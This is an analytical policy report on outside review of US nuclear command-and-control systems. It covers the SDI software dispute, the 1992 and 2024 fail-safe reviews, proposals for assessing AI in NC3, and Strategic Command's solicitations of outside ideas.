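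The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas judged the system by Reagan's goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete. The panel did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect", and wanted a later system good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure of a successful attack. A defence with that more modest goal could lose some of its battle groups and still be useful.

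### The 1988 technology assessment

In the budget legislation for 1986, Congress ordered a classified study of SDI with a public version, and specifically asked whether the software was feasible. Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had put the Eastport report together, both served on the advisory panel. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that there was "a significant probability" of "a catastrophic failure" the first time the system was used in a real war. OTA did not estimate the probability, but used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously. It defined "catastrophic" as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, a threshold it called arbitrary.

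OTA based its judgement largely on experience with other large systems. The long-distance telephone network, for example, had become highly dependable only after years of use and correction. The United States had developed software for defending against missiles at the end of their flight, but not for attacking them during launch or in mid-course. Simulations could help, but they would have to be checked against real data. OTA could not see where that data would come from for mass launches, interference from nuclear explosions, or the countermeasures an enemy would choose.

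OTA also explained why the usual measure of reliability, the average time between failures, could mislead for software. Engineers often assume that hardware parts fail at random and independently, and they can fit a spare when one breaks, but a fresh copy of a faulty program fails under the same conditions as the original. Researchers had recently shown how to calculate a meaningful average for a program if its inputs were characterised in a statistically sound way. For a missile defence, that would require knowing how likely each kind of Soviet attack was.

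SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without complete system tests. This argument has some merit, and OTA itself noted that deterrence already relied on missiles that nobody had used in war. But as the Eastport panel had explained, missiles hardly depend on one another, so engineers can learn a lot by testing them one at a time. A missile defence would have that advantage only if its designers avoided close coordination between its parts.

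Others stated OTA's finding more strongly than OTA did. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. The published report does not go that far. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which rejected the finding, summarised it as a claim that the system would be unreliable.

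OTA delivered the classified version in August 1987 but did not agree on a public text with the Pentagon until the following spring. The Pentagon cleared the software chapter and withheld the last three chapters, on countermeasures and attacks on the satellites. OTA objected that these chapters contained no specific detail useful to an adversary, and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". The software analysis was probably easier to release because so much of it came from civilian experience and published research.

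### What the critics could know without a specification

Parnas's conclusion that the software could not be trusted follows from general facts about large programs and the lack of a realistic test, as does Borning's conclusion about warning computers. Parnas's argument also applies to a decentralised defence, because every battle group would face its first real attack in the same war. Analysts now make the same kind of argument about machine-learning systems and their training data.

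An assessor who expects the software to contain errors would need to know more before concluding that the defence will fail: which parts depend on one another, what the system does when one of them stops, and how many warheads it may let through. Parnas asserted that a missile defence would meet none of the conditions under which programs had coped with breakdowns. Some of those conditions would be missing because the system faces an enemy, but spare capacity and the independence of the parts also depend on design. The Eastport panel showed that designers had choices about such matters, but it did not show that the resulting system would work, since it had only a sketch of one.

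In 1985 a security clearance would not have helped much, because there was no finished specification to read. The panel reported that the military's operational requirements "have not been devised", and Parnas said a proof of correctness would be meaningless partly because there was no specification. If a classified specification had existed, outsiders could still have made the general argument, but they could not have estimated how badly the system would fail.

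By 1988 OTA had a more definite design to examine, a first phase that the SDI Organization hoped to deploy in the 1990s. Its software would be simpler than that of the later phases. The satellites carrying interceptors would be so far apart that each could usually fire at missiles within its range without checking whether another had already fired at them. OTA still expected the software to be extremely complex and saw a significant risk of catastrophic failure. But OTA thought the risk might seem acceptable because a first-phase defence would have little effect on the strategic balance.

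Even doubtful software might help to deter an attack, because Soviet planners could not be sure that the defence would fail. But OTA thought American leaders would not want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a defence that might not work.

### Effects on the programme

The SDI Organization accepted the Eastport report in early 1986 and agreed that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to delay everything else. But GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1987) found little progress in integrating the battle-management design with that of the rest of the system, the panel's central recommendation. Managers had ended some contracts before the work was complete, and 47 per cent of the planned research, by value, lacked proper approval.

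The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) lists a National Test Bed for simulations and a separate battle-management programme. Officials had already proposed the test bed when the panel was writing, so it was not simply a result of the dispute. The panel warned against making it the only simulation centre, because secrecy there would probably restrict access and make the results less credible. It wanted several simulators in different places, checked by academic groups among others.

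The first-phase plan also left out most attacks on warheads in mid-course, which made the software easier to write but the defence less effective. By 1990 the organisation was promoting Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for many small interceptors in orbit that would operate with considerable autonomy. Both changes fit the Eastport panel's advice to rely less on coordination, but cost and vulnerability to attack were also reasons for Brilliant Pebbles. The United States never deployed the space-based defence, so its software was never tried in a real attack, which Parnas had said no test could reproduce.

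## The fail-safe reviews of 1992 and 2024

In 1988 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, suggested shrinking the missile-defence programme into a system that could stop a few missiles fired by accident. Two years later, to make such launches less likely, he proposed that the Pentagon conduct a "fail-safe review" of the safeguards on American nuclear weapons and that President George H. W. Bush challenge the Soviet Union to do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990).

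A fail-safe review is a comprehensive search of a state's nuclear weapons and NC3 for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause the weapons to be used. The United States completed one in 1992 and another in 2024. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, knows of none in the other eight nuclear-armed states. People from outside the nuclear forces had access to secret information in both reviews. The public can read a redacted version of the first report, but apparently nothing of the second.

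Engineers call a device fail-safe if a breakdown leaves it in a harmless state. Berghofer traces the term's nuclear use to a 1958 memorandum by the Air Force chief of staff. Under the plan it describes, bombers could take off on alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. If a bomber's radio failed, the crew would not attack. This would prevent a mistaken attack after a false alarm, but could also stop a genuine order from being carried out. Fail-safe measures therefore serve the "never" half of the always/never requirement and can weaken the "always" half.

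### The Kirkpatrick committee

Nunn preferred that the Pentagon direct the work, that Congress oversee it, and that it involve experts who were not responsible for nuclear weapons safety. If the Pentagon refused, he said, he would try to get enough Senate staff to do it himself. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then chartered the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction, under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Berghofer writes that Congress mandated both this review and the later one. Other accounts describe the first as the administration's own, set up at Nunn's urging.

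The most convenient guide to the committee's work is NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a research and advocacy organisation that Nunn co-founded, so it has an interest in the review's reputation. Cheney's charter gave the committee three tasks:

- To assess whether the command and control system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order reliably and in time.
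- To look for ways to strengthen the safeguards. These included repairing weaknesses in the system, putting coded locks on weapons at sea, and fitting all nuclear weapons with devices to destroy them after launch.
- To consider how to reduce the risk of a nuclear war that began through accident, misinterpretation, miscalculation, terrorism, an unexpected technological breakthrough or a deliberate act.

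Three working groups assisted the committee on security, technology, and risk reduction. Five study groups covered policy and requirements, weapon systems, the command and control system, remote destruction, and coded control devices. NTI's summary names only one member, Kirkpatrick. Berghofer calls the reviewers "semi-independent" because they could read classified information without belonging to the nuclear enterprise.

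According to NTI, three practices ensured the committee's independence. It heard leading authorities from outside government, used red teams (groups that attack a plan as an opponent would), and took account of dissent from the study groups' results. These practices are sensible, but the public evidence does not show that they ensured independence, because the summary omits who the outside authorities were, what the red teams attacked and what the dissenters thought. In the missile-defence dispute five years earlier, readers could compare a dissenting panellist's published reasons with the panel's published answer.

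### Locks and destruct devices

Nunn and the armed services had already disagreed about the two devices named in the charter. The Navy was the only service whose nuclear weapons did not have permissive action links, which are coded locks meant to make a weapon unusable without an order from the president. As nuclear cruise missiles spread to many of the Navy's smaller ships, some independent experts feared that more sailors would be able to launch one. The Navy replied that locks were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence.

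A calculation shows what information the committee would have needed to judge this. Suppose a lock reduces the yearly chance of an unauthorised launch by *u*, the president orders a launch in a given year with probability *w*, and the lock makes a valid order fail with probability *d*, for instance because the code does not reach the submarine. The lock then prevents an average of *u* unauthorised launches a year and causes *wd* failures to carry out a real order. If *w* were one in a thousand and *d* one in a hundred, *wd* would be one in 100,000. By the Navy's argument, the lock could also raise *w*, because an enemy who believed that *d* was large might be more willing to attack. People must still judge how bad each kind of failure would be, but a reviewer with a clearance, unlike an outsider, could at least ask for the communication tests from which to estimate *d*.

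Destruct devices would let commanders destroy a missile in flight if they had launched it by mistake, but the Air Force and the Navy said an enemy might discover how to trigger them and so defeat an American strike. Nunn answered that a country planning to build "Star Wars" ought to be able to develop a secure radio link to its own missiles. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist and arms-control consultant, thought the review was overdue, but said it might be time only to explore whether a destruct device was technically possible without making the missiles vulnerable.

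The committee first considered destruct devices for long-range missiles and cruise missiles, and later added short-range attack missiles and bombs. NTI's summary lists five options from the committee's report but does not define them: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. "Active enable" may mean that a weapon stays harmless unless it receives a further signal after launch, as in Richard Garwin's proposal for launch on warning, whereas "active destruct" suggests a signal to self-destruct. A jammed radio link would then keep the first kind of weapon harmless but leave the second kind armed.

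### What the Pentagon released and carried out

The committee finished its report in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. It found that the threat of a massive surprise attack on the United States had virtually disappeared, and was more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and a less predictable world. The released recommendations mostly concern other countries. They include agreements to consult after a nuclear incident, crisis communications among several states, cooperation with Russia on launch warnings, and a shared vocabulary for command and control. The committee also wanted higher standards of personnel reliability, and wanted the United States to share some safety and security technology case by case.

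Most of the findings and recommendations are still secret, including an entire paragraph on reducing risks with China. Andreasen (2024) writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that the commission "authorized" more than 50 steps, although an advisory committee can only recommend them. He was the National Security Council's staff director for defence policy and arms control from 1993 to 2001, when the Pentagon would have been acting on the report.

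Outsiders can trace one of these steps with confidence, the Navy's addition of coded control devices to its ballistic-missile submarines. NTI's researchers date its completion to 1996 or 1997. They found the plans in the Pentagon's 1995 annual statement to Congress and in the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, which the Nautilus Institute's *1994 Nuclear Posture Review* describes as a department-wide study of policy, forces, operations and safety. The 1992 review probably influenced the Navy, since the service had resisted locks for years and accepted them soon afterwards. But the end of the Cold War had also made the Navy's argument about deterrence less pressing, and Nunn chaired the committee that oversaw its budget until 1995.

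The evidence for other steps is limited. At least one public statement indicates that the Pentagon clarified procedures for the emergency action messages that carry launch orders. A Pentagon paper of November 1991 mentions at least four of the risk-reduction measures, but the committee was still working at that time. NTI acknowledges that the ideas could have passed in either direction or simply been common sense. NTI found little public information on destruct devices or on most improvements to the command system. The public record doesn't show whether the Pentagon ignored a recommendation or made a repair without announcing it.

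### The review that ended in 2024

Nunn revived the idea in March 2020 in remarks for the fiftieth anniversary of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The campaign also drew on two NTI reports about cyber threats to nuclear systems. Nunn and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary who led NTI with him, argued for new reviews in *Foreign Affairs* and the *Washington Post*. NTI says it also worked with Congress on the mandate.

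Section 1644 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, which became law on 27 December 2021, required the secretary of defense to provide for an "independent review of the safety, security, and reliability of covered nuclear systems" and to ensure that the reviewers worked in a manner similar to the Kirkpatrick committee. Congress cited new threats "in the cyber, space, and information warfare domains" over the previous three decades. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to commission the review and said it would cover nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it.

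Berghofer dates the review to 2022, but the posture review still described it as a future task that October, and Andreasen expected the results in autumn 2024. NTI and Berghofer agree that it ended before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. NTI states that Congress received a briefing, while Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that it had not yet had one. NTI is more likely to be right, because it had worked with Congress on the law and states the briefing as a fact. Berghofer also noted that the new administration had made no public statement about the review or its plans for the findings.

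Neither of them names the people who conducted the review. Berghofer says only that, like their predecessors, they were semi-independent third parties with access to classified information. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet published after the posture review, states that the law required a federal advisory committee. But the sentences Andreasen quotes from section 1644 also allowed the secretary to "provide for the conduct of" a similar review through another kind of body. The difference matters because a federal advisory committee has to file a charter, which would have given the public a statement of its task.

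It is also unclear whether the reviewers examined AI. The passages of section 1644 that Andreasen and Berghofer quote do not mention it. Andreasen and NTI both give AI as a reason for holding such reviews, but that shows only what the campaigners hoped for. The posture review put warning systems and NC3 within the fail-safe review's scope, so the reviewers could have looked at any AI they found there. But they finished before the US defence act for 2025 had produced any new practice on AI and nuclear safeguards, and they could not have tested models that the Pentagon adopted later.

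No unclassified summary of the second review appears to exist. NTI's collection of documents on fail-safe reviews includes the redacted 1992 report, the text of section 1644 and a State Department official's speech, but nothing from the second review. NTI had campaigned for that review for years and would probably have included a public summary if it had known of one.

NTI's fact sheet made four recommendations for the review. The table compares them with what outsiders can establish about it.

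| NTI's recommendation | What is public |
|---|---|
| Independent reviewers, working at an appropriate level of classification, with significant input from the private sector, scientists and government | Congress required independence. Berghofer describes the reviewers as semi-independent, but their names and the experts they consulted are not public. |
| A mandate for technical, procedural, capital and policy recommendations, covering American actions and steps with other nuclear states | The law and the posture review give the subject. The recommendations are not public. |
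| Direction from the president, who should expect broad, innovative and practical proposals | The administration promised the review in its posture review. Any further instructions are not public. |
| Input and oversight from Congress, which should support important results where appropriate | Congress ordered the review and, according to NTI, received a briefing. Its response is not public. |

NTI's recommendation on classification was about giving reviewers enough access. NTI relied on Congress to find out what the reviewers had concluded and to press for action, and it did not ask for a public report. That may have been realistic, but it means the campaign could achieve its goals without the public learning anything about the condition of the system.

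### Proposals for regular reviews

Thirty-two years passed between the two reports. Andreasen wants future presidents to make such reviews regular, to keep pace with new threats. Congress already requires a biennial assessment of nuclear delivery platforms and the command and control system, and a yearly assessment of that system's resilience to cyberattack, both under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* chapter. A fail-safe review is broader than either because it also considers people, procedures and policy. Andreasen would even include limits on the president's sole authority to order nuclear use.

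NTI also wants every other nuclear-armed state to conduct its own fail-safe review. Nunn and Moniz called for this at the Munich Security Conference in February 2023, together with Des Browne, Wolfgang Ischinger and Igor Ivanov, former senior officials from Britain, Germany and Russia. Another 34 dignitaries from 12 countries supported their statement. Partner organisations have since held workshops on China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. NTI describes the participants as officials and experts, whereas the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe* refers to non-governmental partners. The partner organisations published agreed summaries of the meetings, so outsiders can read what the participants thought about reviews, but the summaries are not reviews of any country's weapons.

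Supporters point out that such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification, so a government can begin one while arms-control talks are stalled. But without verification, other states cannot tell a thorough review from a superficial one. If China announced that it had reviewed its warning software and found it safe, American planners would have only the announcement as evidence. The reviews could still reduce the danger, because fixing a fault makes a system safer even if other states don't know about it, but they would do less to reduce mistrust.

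Berghofer argues that governments can be more open without giving away secrets, and offers France as an example. French law describes a system of government control over the nuclear deterrent in which the people responsible for security report through a separate chain from those who would carry out an order. A special gendarmerie unit helps guard the weapons, and there is an established arrangement for informing Parliament. French officials dislike the term "fail-safe" for this system because they consider the system specific to their own arsenal. The public can learn from this who is responsible for what, but not how well the safeguards work.

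Britain publishes less. Its Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group appears to monitor and audit weaknesses throughout the nuclear deterrent, but Berghofer says the group is surrounded by secrecy. She found only one discussion of the subject in Parliament in recent years, after Browne asked whether the government planned a review like the American one. She proposed that Britain and France each explain their safeguards in a paper for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Parliament and other governments could read these papers, but the ministries that run the safeguards would write them.

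The European Leadership Network has also published a self-assessment framework, by Belen Bianco and Rishi Paul, for emerging and disruptive technologies in NC3 and nuclear decision-making. The framework gives AI a more definite place than the quoted terms of section 1644 do. Because it is public, outsiders can criticise it and ask a government whether it has used it. But the government would be assessing itself, and outsiders would see its answers only if it released them. A state that wanted to reassure its neighbours could, for example, publish its answers on policy and responsibility and withhold those about particular weaknesses.

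The most detailed proposal for AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. This memo, by a fellow on a six-month policy programme, calls for one standard method of assessing AI in NC3 and in the maintenance of the nuclear stockpile, with stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation. A model that predicts how warheads age carries less operational risk than one that interprets signs of an attack, but it might still leak weapon data.

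The memo would have assessors examine three kinds of risk. They would first measure how often a model confidently produces false information, using data like what it would process in service, because public benchmarks may not resemble secret sensor data. They would also observe how much operators rely on the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, red teams would attack the model and its operators together, such as by corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. These trials would produce some of the evidence on automation bias that outsiders currently lack. But simulated fatigue can only approximate the stress of a real nuclear alert, and red teams can only test the attacks they think of.

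Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration (which maintains the warheads), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the method. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would then apply it with Strategic Command. The memo also proposes that DARPA and CDAO join the Nuclear Weapons Council, either as full members or through a subcommittee. On the council, senior defence and energy officials approve military requirements and settle trade-offs. DARPA and CDAO could then object before the council commits to a design, whereas a fail-safe review may come years after a system enters service.

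Every body involved is part of the government. Strategic Command knows the operating conditions best, but it wants to use AI in its modernisation and would help judge the result. CDAO might be somewhat more independent, though it too is a Pentagon office. The memo does not provide for an outside assessor or for publishing results, so the public would probably learn at most that the framework existed. The framework would make assessment more regular and technical than the fail-safe reviews, but less independent.

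### What cleared panels can and cannot offer

A cleared panel can look for faults that no outsider can find. Alan Borning, for example, repeated the official account of the November 1979 alert because he could not see the secret letter in which NORAD's commander left the cause open. A reviewer with access could have read that letter and asked for the evidence behind it. With similar access to an AI system, a reviewer could determine whether one model interprets the data from both kinds of warning sensor.

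Secrecy may also encourage people to speak freely, because an officer may be more willing to describe a dangerous shortcut if the account will not reach a newspaper or a foreign intelligence service. Neither review has produced public evidence of how candid its witnesses were. Classification does not hide an officer's criticism from senior officers, who can read the report and may decide on the officer's next promotion. A panel that wants candour also has to protect witnesses from their superiors, and outsiders do not know whether either review did so.

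The public has to trust how a review was set up as well as the panel's honesty, because a sponsor can influence even a truthful report by choosing the members, limiting the questions or setting a short deadline. Cleared experts may also share assumptions because they have worked on the same programmes. When David Parnas complained that his fellow panellists stood to profit from missile defence, readers could weigh the charge against the panel's published reasoning. They cannot do this for the 2024 review. If one of its members thought it had neglected AI, the objection may be recorded only in a classified file.

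Other outside reviews have published much more:

- A House committee's three-member panel on warhead safety released its findings, part of which appeared in a journal as Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*. That extract told readers that the government had temporarily taken one type of missile off alert bombers because of the risk of an accidental detonation.
- The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) examined the systemic causes of a serious lapse in handling.
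- The Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I Report* (2008) covered the Air Force's nuclear mission and appeared three months after the defense secretary had appointed the group.
- For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2014), reviewers visited all the Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States and three sites in Europe.

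These reports show that an outside panel can review secret nuclear matters and still report to the public. The comparison is imperfect because an account of poor management or careless handling helps an attacker less than a list of weaknesses in the path of a launch order. The Pentagon has good reason to withhold that list, but the reason does not apply to the reviewers' names, their mandate, whether they examined AI, or how many recommendations the department accepted. For the 1992 review, the Pentagon released the mandate, the structure of the working groups and even the kinds of destruct device under study.

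An outsider with that much information about the 2024 review could judge whether its members were independent and whether they had asked about machine-learning systems. The outsider would still have to trust their technical conclusions, unless the government adopted a way to check a secret system without disclosing it. The review may well have made American nuclear forces safer, but for now officials cannot reasonably cite it to the public as evidence that AI in those forces is safe.

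## US Strategic Command's requests for outside ideas since 2018

In November 2018, US Strategic Command invited companies and universities to suggest how it should replace the American NC3 system, sixteen months before Nunn called for a second fail-safe review. Strategic Command mostly wanted solutions, whereas the fail-safe reviewers had access to secret files and looked for weaknesses. It has sought ideas through several kinds of public notice, including the request for information (RFI), in which the government asks for ideas or capabilities before it offers any contract. Almost anyone can read an RFI, but answering one doesn't entitle anyone to see the existing system or receive a reply.

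### The white papers of 2019

The defense secretary had just widened the NC3 powers of General John Hyten, who then led the command. In *Statement of John E. Hyten* (2019), Hyten told senators that his command had become responsible for the system's operations, requirements and engineering on 3 October 2018. He was setting up an NC3 Enterprise Center to do this work. The center could design the new system but not buy it, because the armed services control purchasing. Its director told SpaceNews (2019) that the existing system consisted of more than 100 programmes.

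The request followed in November. Nelson reports in *Stratcom Seeks Input to Update Nuclear C3 Enterprise Architecture* that the command wanted ideas from companies and academics about a system for 2030 to 2080. It asked what should determine the responsibilities, missions and roles of the organisation managing that system, and which policy and technical problems might arise in designing it. Respondents had until 15 February 2019 to submit a white paper of at most six pages. Hyten was to discuss the results with the deputy defense secretary and the military chiefs in April.

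Six pages on a fifty-year system are enough to describe a concept but not a design that anyone could test, and some companies preferred this. Hyten also met industry executives informally in Washington, where he urged them to move fast and avoid getting bogged down in studies. Ken Peterman, who ran the satellite company ViaSat's government business, told SpaceNews afterwards that officials should "tell us the problem" and leave the solutions open. He suggested that NC3 messages should be able to move among many commercial and military satellites, so that losing one would matter less. That is a reasonable way to avoid a single point of failure, and it would also create business for companies like his.

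Hyten had meanwhile been consulting contractors, national laboratories, university researchers and federally funded research centres. According to Air Force Magazine's *Military to Vet NC3 Enterprise Proposals*, he told a Senate hearing on 26 February 2019 that when he brought everyone together in a room, "the answer ended up looking like it used to", but they gave him "very, very innovative answers" when he kept them separate.

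Hyten was describing his impression of these consultations, and he did not say how many people took part, what they proposed or how he judged innovation. A group may return to the old design because its members defer to one another, or because one of them knows why a new idea will fail. Hyten's written statement for the hearing supports the first explanation. He complained that the military rewarded people for never failing, which encouraged them to preserve the status quo. But NC3 has to work every time, so caution about an untried design may also have been good engineering.

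Strategic Command does not appear to have published the white papers, a list of the contributors or a summary of the recommendations. At the February hearing, Hyten said the ideas had arrived the previous week and that he would turn them into a broad set of "mission needs". He would discuss further details only in a classified setting, according to *STRATCOM Seeking Aid from Industry to Protect Next NC3 System* (Machi, 2019). A reader could request the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act allows agencies to withhold companies' confidential commercial information as well as classified material.

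At least one response to Hyten's call is public because its authors published it. *The Next Generation NC3 Enterprise*, by three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared in the *Journal of Science Policy & Governance*. It compares three options for 2030 to 2080: upgrading the existing system, combining it with new technology, or building an entirely new one. It recommends the combination, partly to keep the strengths of the current design. This is more cautious than Hyten's remark about separate contributors would suggest, though one paper may not be representative of the responses. The National Nuclear Security Administration funded the research, so the researchers were not fully independent of the nuclear enterprise, but they were free to publish.

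By April, Hyten was describing a future network that would combine commercial systems with hardened military satellites, ground fibre and links between aircraft. He told reporters that a message encrypted at both ends could safely pass through a commercial network. Older NC3 links followed a known route that engineers protected heavily, whereas the new system would have so many routes that an enemy could not block them all. Air Force Magazine's *Hyten* (2019) reported that he was turning industry's recommendations into requirements. The network he described resembles Peterman's proposal, but without the submissions an outsider cannot tell whether the idea came from ViaSat, another contributor or Hyten's own staff.

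In an interview from the pandemic years, a U.S. Strategic Command representative confirmed that the command had a Mission Need Statement for NC3 and a third round of guidance directing the services' investments, but said he could not go into much detail. Hyten had promised to produce a statement of the same name from the white papers, so the contributors may well have influenced it, though they cannot check whether it reflects their advice.

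### Asking for solutions and asking for criticism

A request for solutions attracts people with technology to offer, who have much more reason to describe what it can do than to explain how it might fail or why the military should not use it. Someone who thinks a warning centre should contain no machine-learning system has nothing to sell. The Enterprise Center's director, Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, told SpaceNews that the organisations Hyten visited wanted to help with the thinking and were not just "selling the next best thing". That may be true of many of them, but their answers would still depend on what they were asked.

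The 2018 request was better than a simple call for products because it also asked about policy and technical problems in designing a future system. The command did not ask respondents to find faults in the system it was operating, and they would have needed more information to give useful answers. Hyten told the senators that in his two years and three months in command he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces. An outside critic would need the outage records to examine this important claim about reliability.

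Hyten's observation about separate contributors applies differently to criticism than to design. A new network needs one coherent design, so someone must eventually reconcile the innovative answers, and Hyten acknowledged that he still had to work out how. Critics do not have to agree with one another. If each of *n* people, working independently, has a chance *d* of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*, or about 88 per cent for 20 people and a *d* of one in ten. If the same people first settle on a joint view, they may do little better than one person.

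The result depends heavily on how much of the design the reviewers see. If they see so little that *d*, each reviewer's chance of finding the flaw, is only one in a thousand, 20 of them have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Experts who have worked for the same contractors may also miss the same things, in which case the formula overstates their chance of finding the flaw. To get useful criticism, Strategic Command would therefore have to show reviewers part of the design, choose people with different backgrounds and collect their objections separately.

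Hyten needed such people for at least one question. In April 2019 he asked how the military could certify the new system so that a president would always trust it, and answered, "We don't know how to do that yet." The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had studied a related problem in 2017. James Chow, its former vice chair, said that nobody could assure such a system "to 100 percent". The board recommended judging how much risk a digital system could tolerate before it became unreliable or unusable, because a simple pass-or-fail rating would hide differences in tolerance.

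Strategic Command also discussed problems with outsiders in other settings. While the 2018 request was open, Hyten took part in an NC3 workshop at Stanford University, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *DAAA Newsletter* (2019). Fifty specialists met there to discuss how the command systems of several nuclear-armed states might interact in a conflict. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues published a synthesis, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019), less than four months later. The public can therefore read more about what these experts thought than about the white papers, even though Hyten was directly involved in both.

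On 1 May 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, held another workshop at Strategic Command's headquarters. The participants included technical, operational and policy specialists earlier in their careers. The brief CSIS published afterwards covers political, informational and fiscal risks to NC3, which were the risks participants could most easily discuss in public.

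The command's Academic Alliance, a network of universities, reached many more people. Its March 2019 conference drew over 200 participants from 46 universities and other organisations. Hyten spent more than an hour with students and faculty and encouraged them to think about policy and strategy as well as technology. The papers covered subjects from deterrence in space to China's use of AI, but none of the titles in the newsletter mentions NC3. The alliance helps students learn about deterrence and lets the command hear their views, but it did not assess the command's own systems.

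### The NC3 Innovation Alliance

In March 2026 the Enterprise Center tried a more lasting arrangement, inviting organisations to join an NC3 Innovation Alliance under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract through which a federal laboratory works with partners outside the federal government. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but federal law does not let it pay its partners under a CRADA. Members would have to fund their own work, though the research might lead to a separate contract.

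U.S. Strategic Command's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) Opportunity* (2026) opens the alliance to companies, universities, non-profit organisations and state or local governments. Each must be based in the United States, be free of foreign ownership, control or influence, and have the registrations federal contractors use. It must also name a person with legal authority to bind it to the agreement. The announcement does not list a security clearance as a requirement.

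The ownership rule is meant to stop other governments from gaining access to NC3 research through members under foreign control, but it also excludes useful critics. A Canadian university cannot join, although Canada shares responsibility for NORAD's warnings, and neither can a British institute that studies automation bias. An American academic without a willing institution would also have difficulty joining, because the rules are written for organisations that can sign contracts.

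The announcement appeared on 4 March, and interested organisations had until 27 March to send a description of their capabilities or a CV. The center would then send the proposed agreement, through the Pentagon's secure file-exchange service, only to those it found eligible. An outsider therefore cannot read the terms on publication, ownership of results or access to government information before applying, although these terms would determine whether a member could act as an independent assessor.

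Federal law also lets the government withhold some information produced under these agreements for up to five years, even if it is unclassified. This encourages companies to share work that competitors could copy, but it could delay publication of a study of an AI system's errors until the military was already using a later version.

The research topics include applications of AI, machine learning and quantum technology to command, control and communications. They also include cybersecurity, software and hardware assurance, communication networks, resilient design, and protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The AI topic concerns "application", but a critical study of AI could fit under software assurance, which means building justified confidence that software works as intended and lacks exploitable flaws. The list has no separate topics for missed attacks,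 false alarms or officers' reliance on a model's advice, although it is open to additions.

The center expects its partners to do better research and testing together than they could "in isolation". Hyten's experience in 2019 was nearly the opposite. Both can be true, because companies may have their best ideas separately and still need shared equipment to test them. But members that work closely together may come to share assumptions, and the announcement does not provide for separate or dissenting assessments.

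The alliance's full membership does not appear to be public. Nebraska Defense Research Corporation says it is part of a new NC3 initiative under a cooperative research agreement. This initiative is very probably the alliance, because the corporation is based in Bellevue, next to Strategic Command's headquarters, and its list of topics is almost identical to the alliance's. It describes the other contributors only as small businesses, technology developers and research institutions. It has not said which topics it will study or whether it will publish its results.

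### What procurement notices reveal

More specific notices can reveal less to the public, because the details are in attachments or go to a smaller group. In May 2025 the U.S. Air Force asked for information about a classified maintenance system for Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, and gave companies four weeks to respond. According to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication (NC3) Classified Maintenance Information System (CMIS)* (2025), the project would begin with a limited set of uses in NC3. The public summary gives that purpose and refers companies to an attachment for the full request.

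Maintenance systems generally record faults and repairs, so this one could eventually hold some of the failure records an outside assessor would most want. Outsiders can learn from the notice that the Air Force intends to build the system, but not how often NC3 equipment fails. Journalists use contract records like this to learn what the military is buying, but rarely to find out whether it works.

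In December 2024, a contracting office at Offutt Air Force Base, where Strategic Command is based, requested information on mobile command-and-control systems. The U.S. Air Force's *Mobile Command and Control Systems (MC2S) Request for Information* again put the technical and management questions in an attachment. The summary does not mention nuclear forces, and the office's location alone does not justify counting the project as part of NC3.

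The government gives some work to companies it has already admitted to a pool. The U.S. Air Force's *NC3 Advanced Concepts Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) On-Boarding Request For Information (RFI)* invites new companies to join such a pool for NC3 modernisation. A broad agency announcement is a general call for research proposals under which an agency can later fund particular projects. Companies that join the pool are closer to future contracts, so they are better informed than the public and have more reason to stay on good terms with the government.

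Strategic Command has also sought assessments from a single supplier. In its *Notice of Intent Sole Source* (2022), the Defense Information Systems Agency announced a plan to negotiate with Raytheon, without competition, over "operational assessments" for the NC3 Enterprise Center. The agency promised to publish a redacted justification within 14 days of awarding the contract. That document might explain why the agency wanted Raytheon, but it would not be a substitute for the assessments. Raytheon also makes satellite terminals for NC3, and the notice does not make clear whether the company would be assessing its own equipment.

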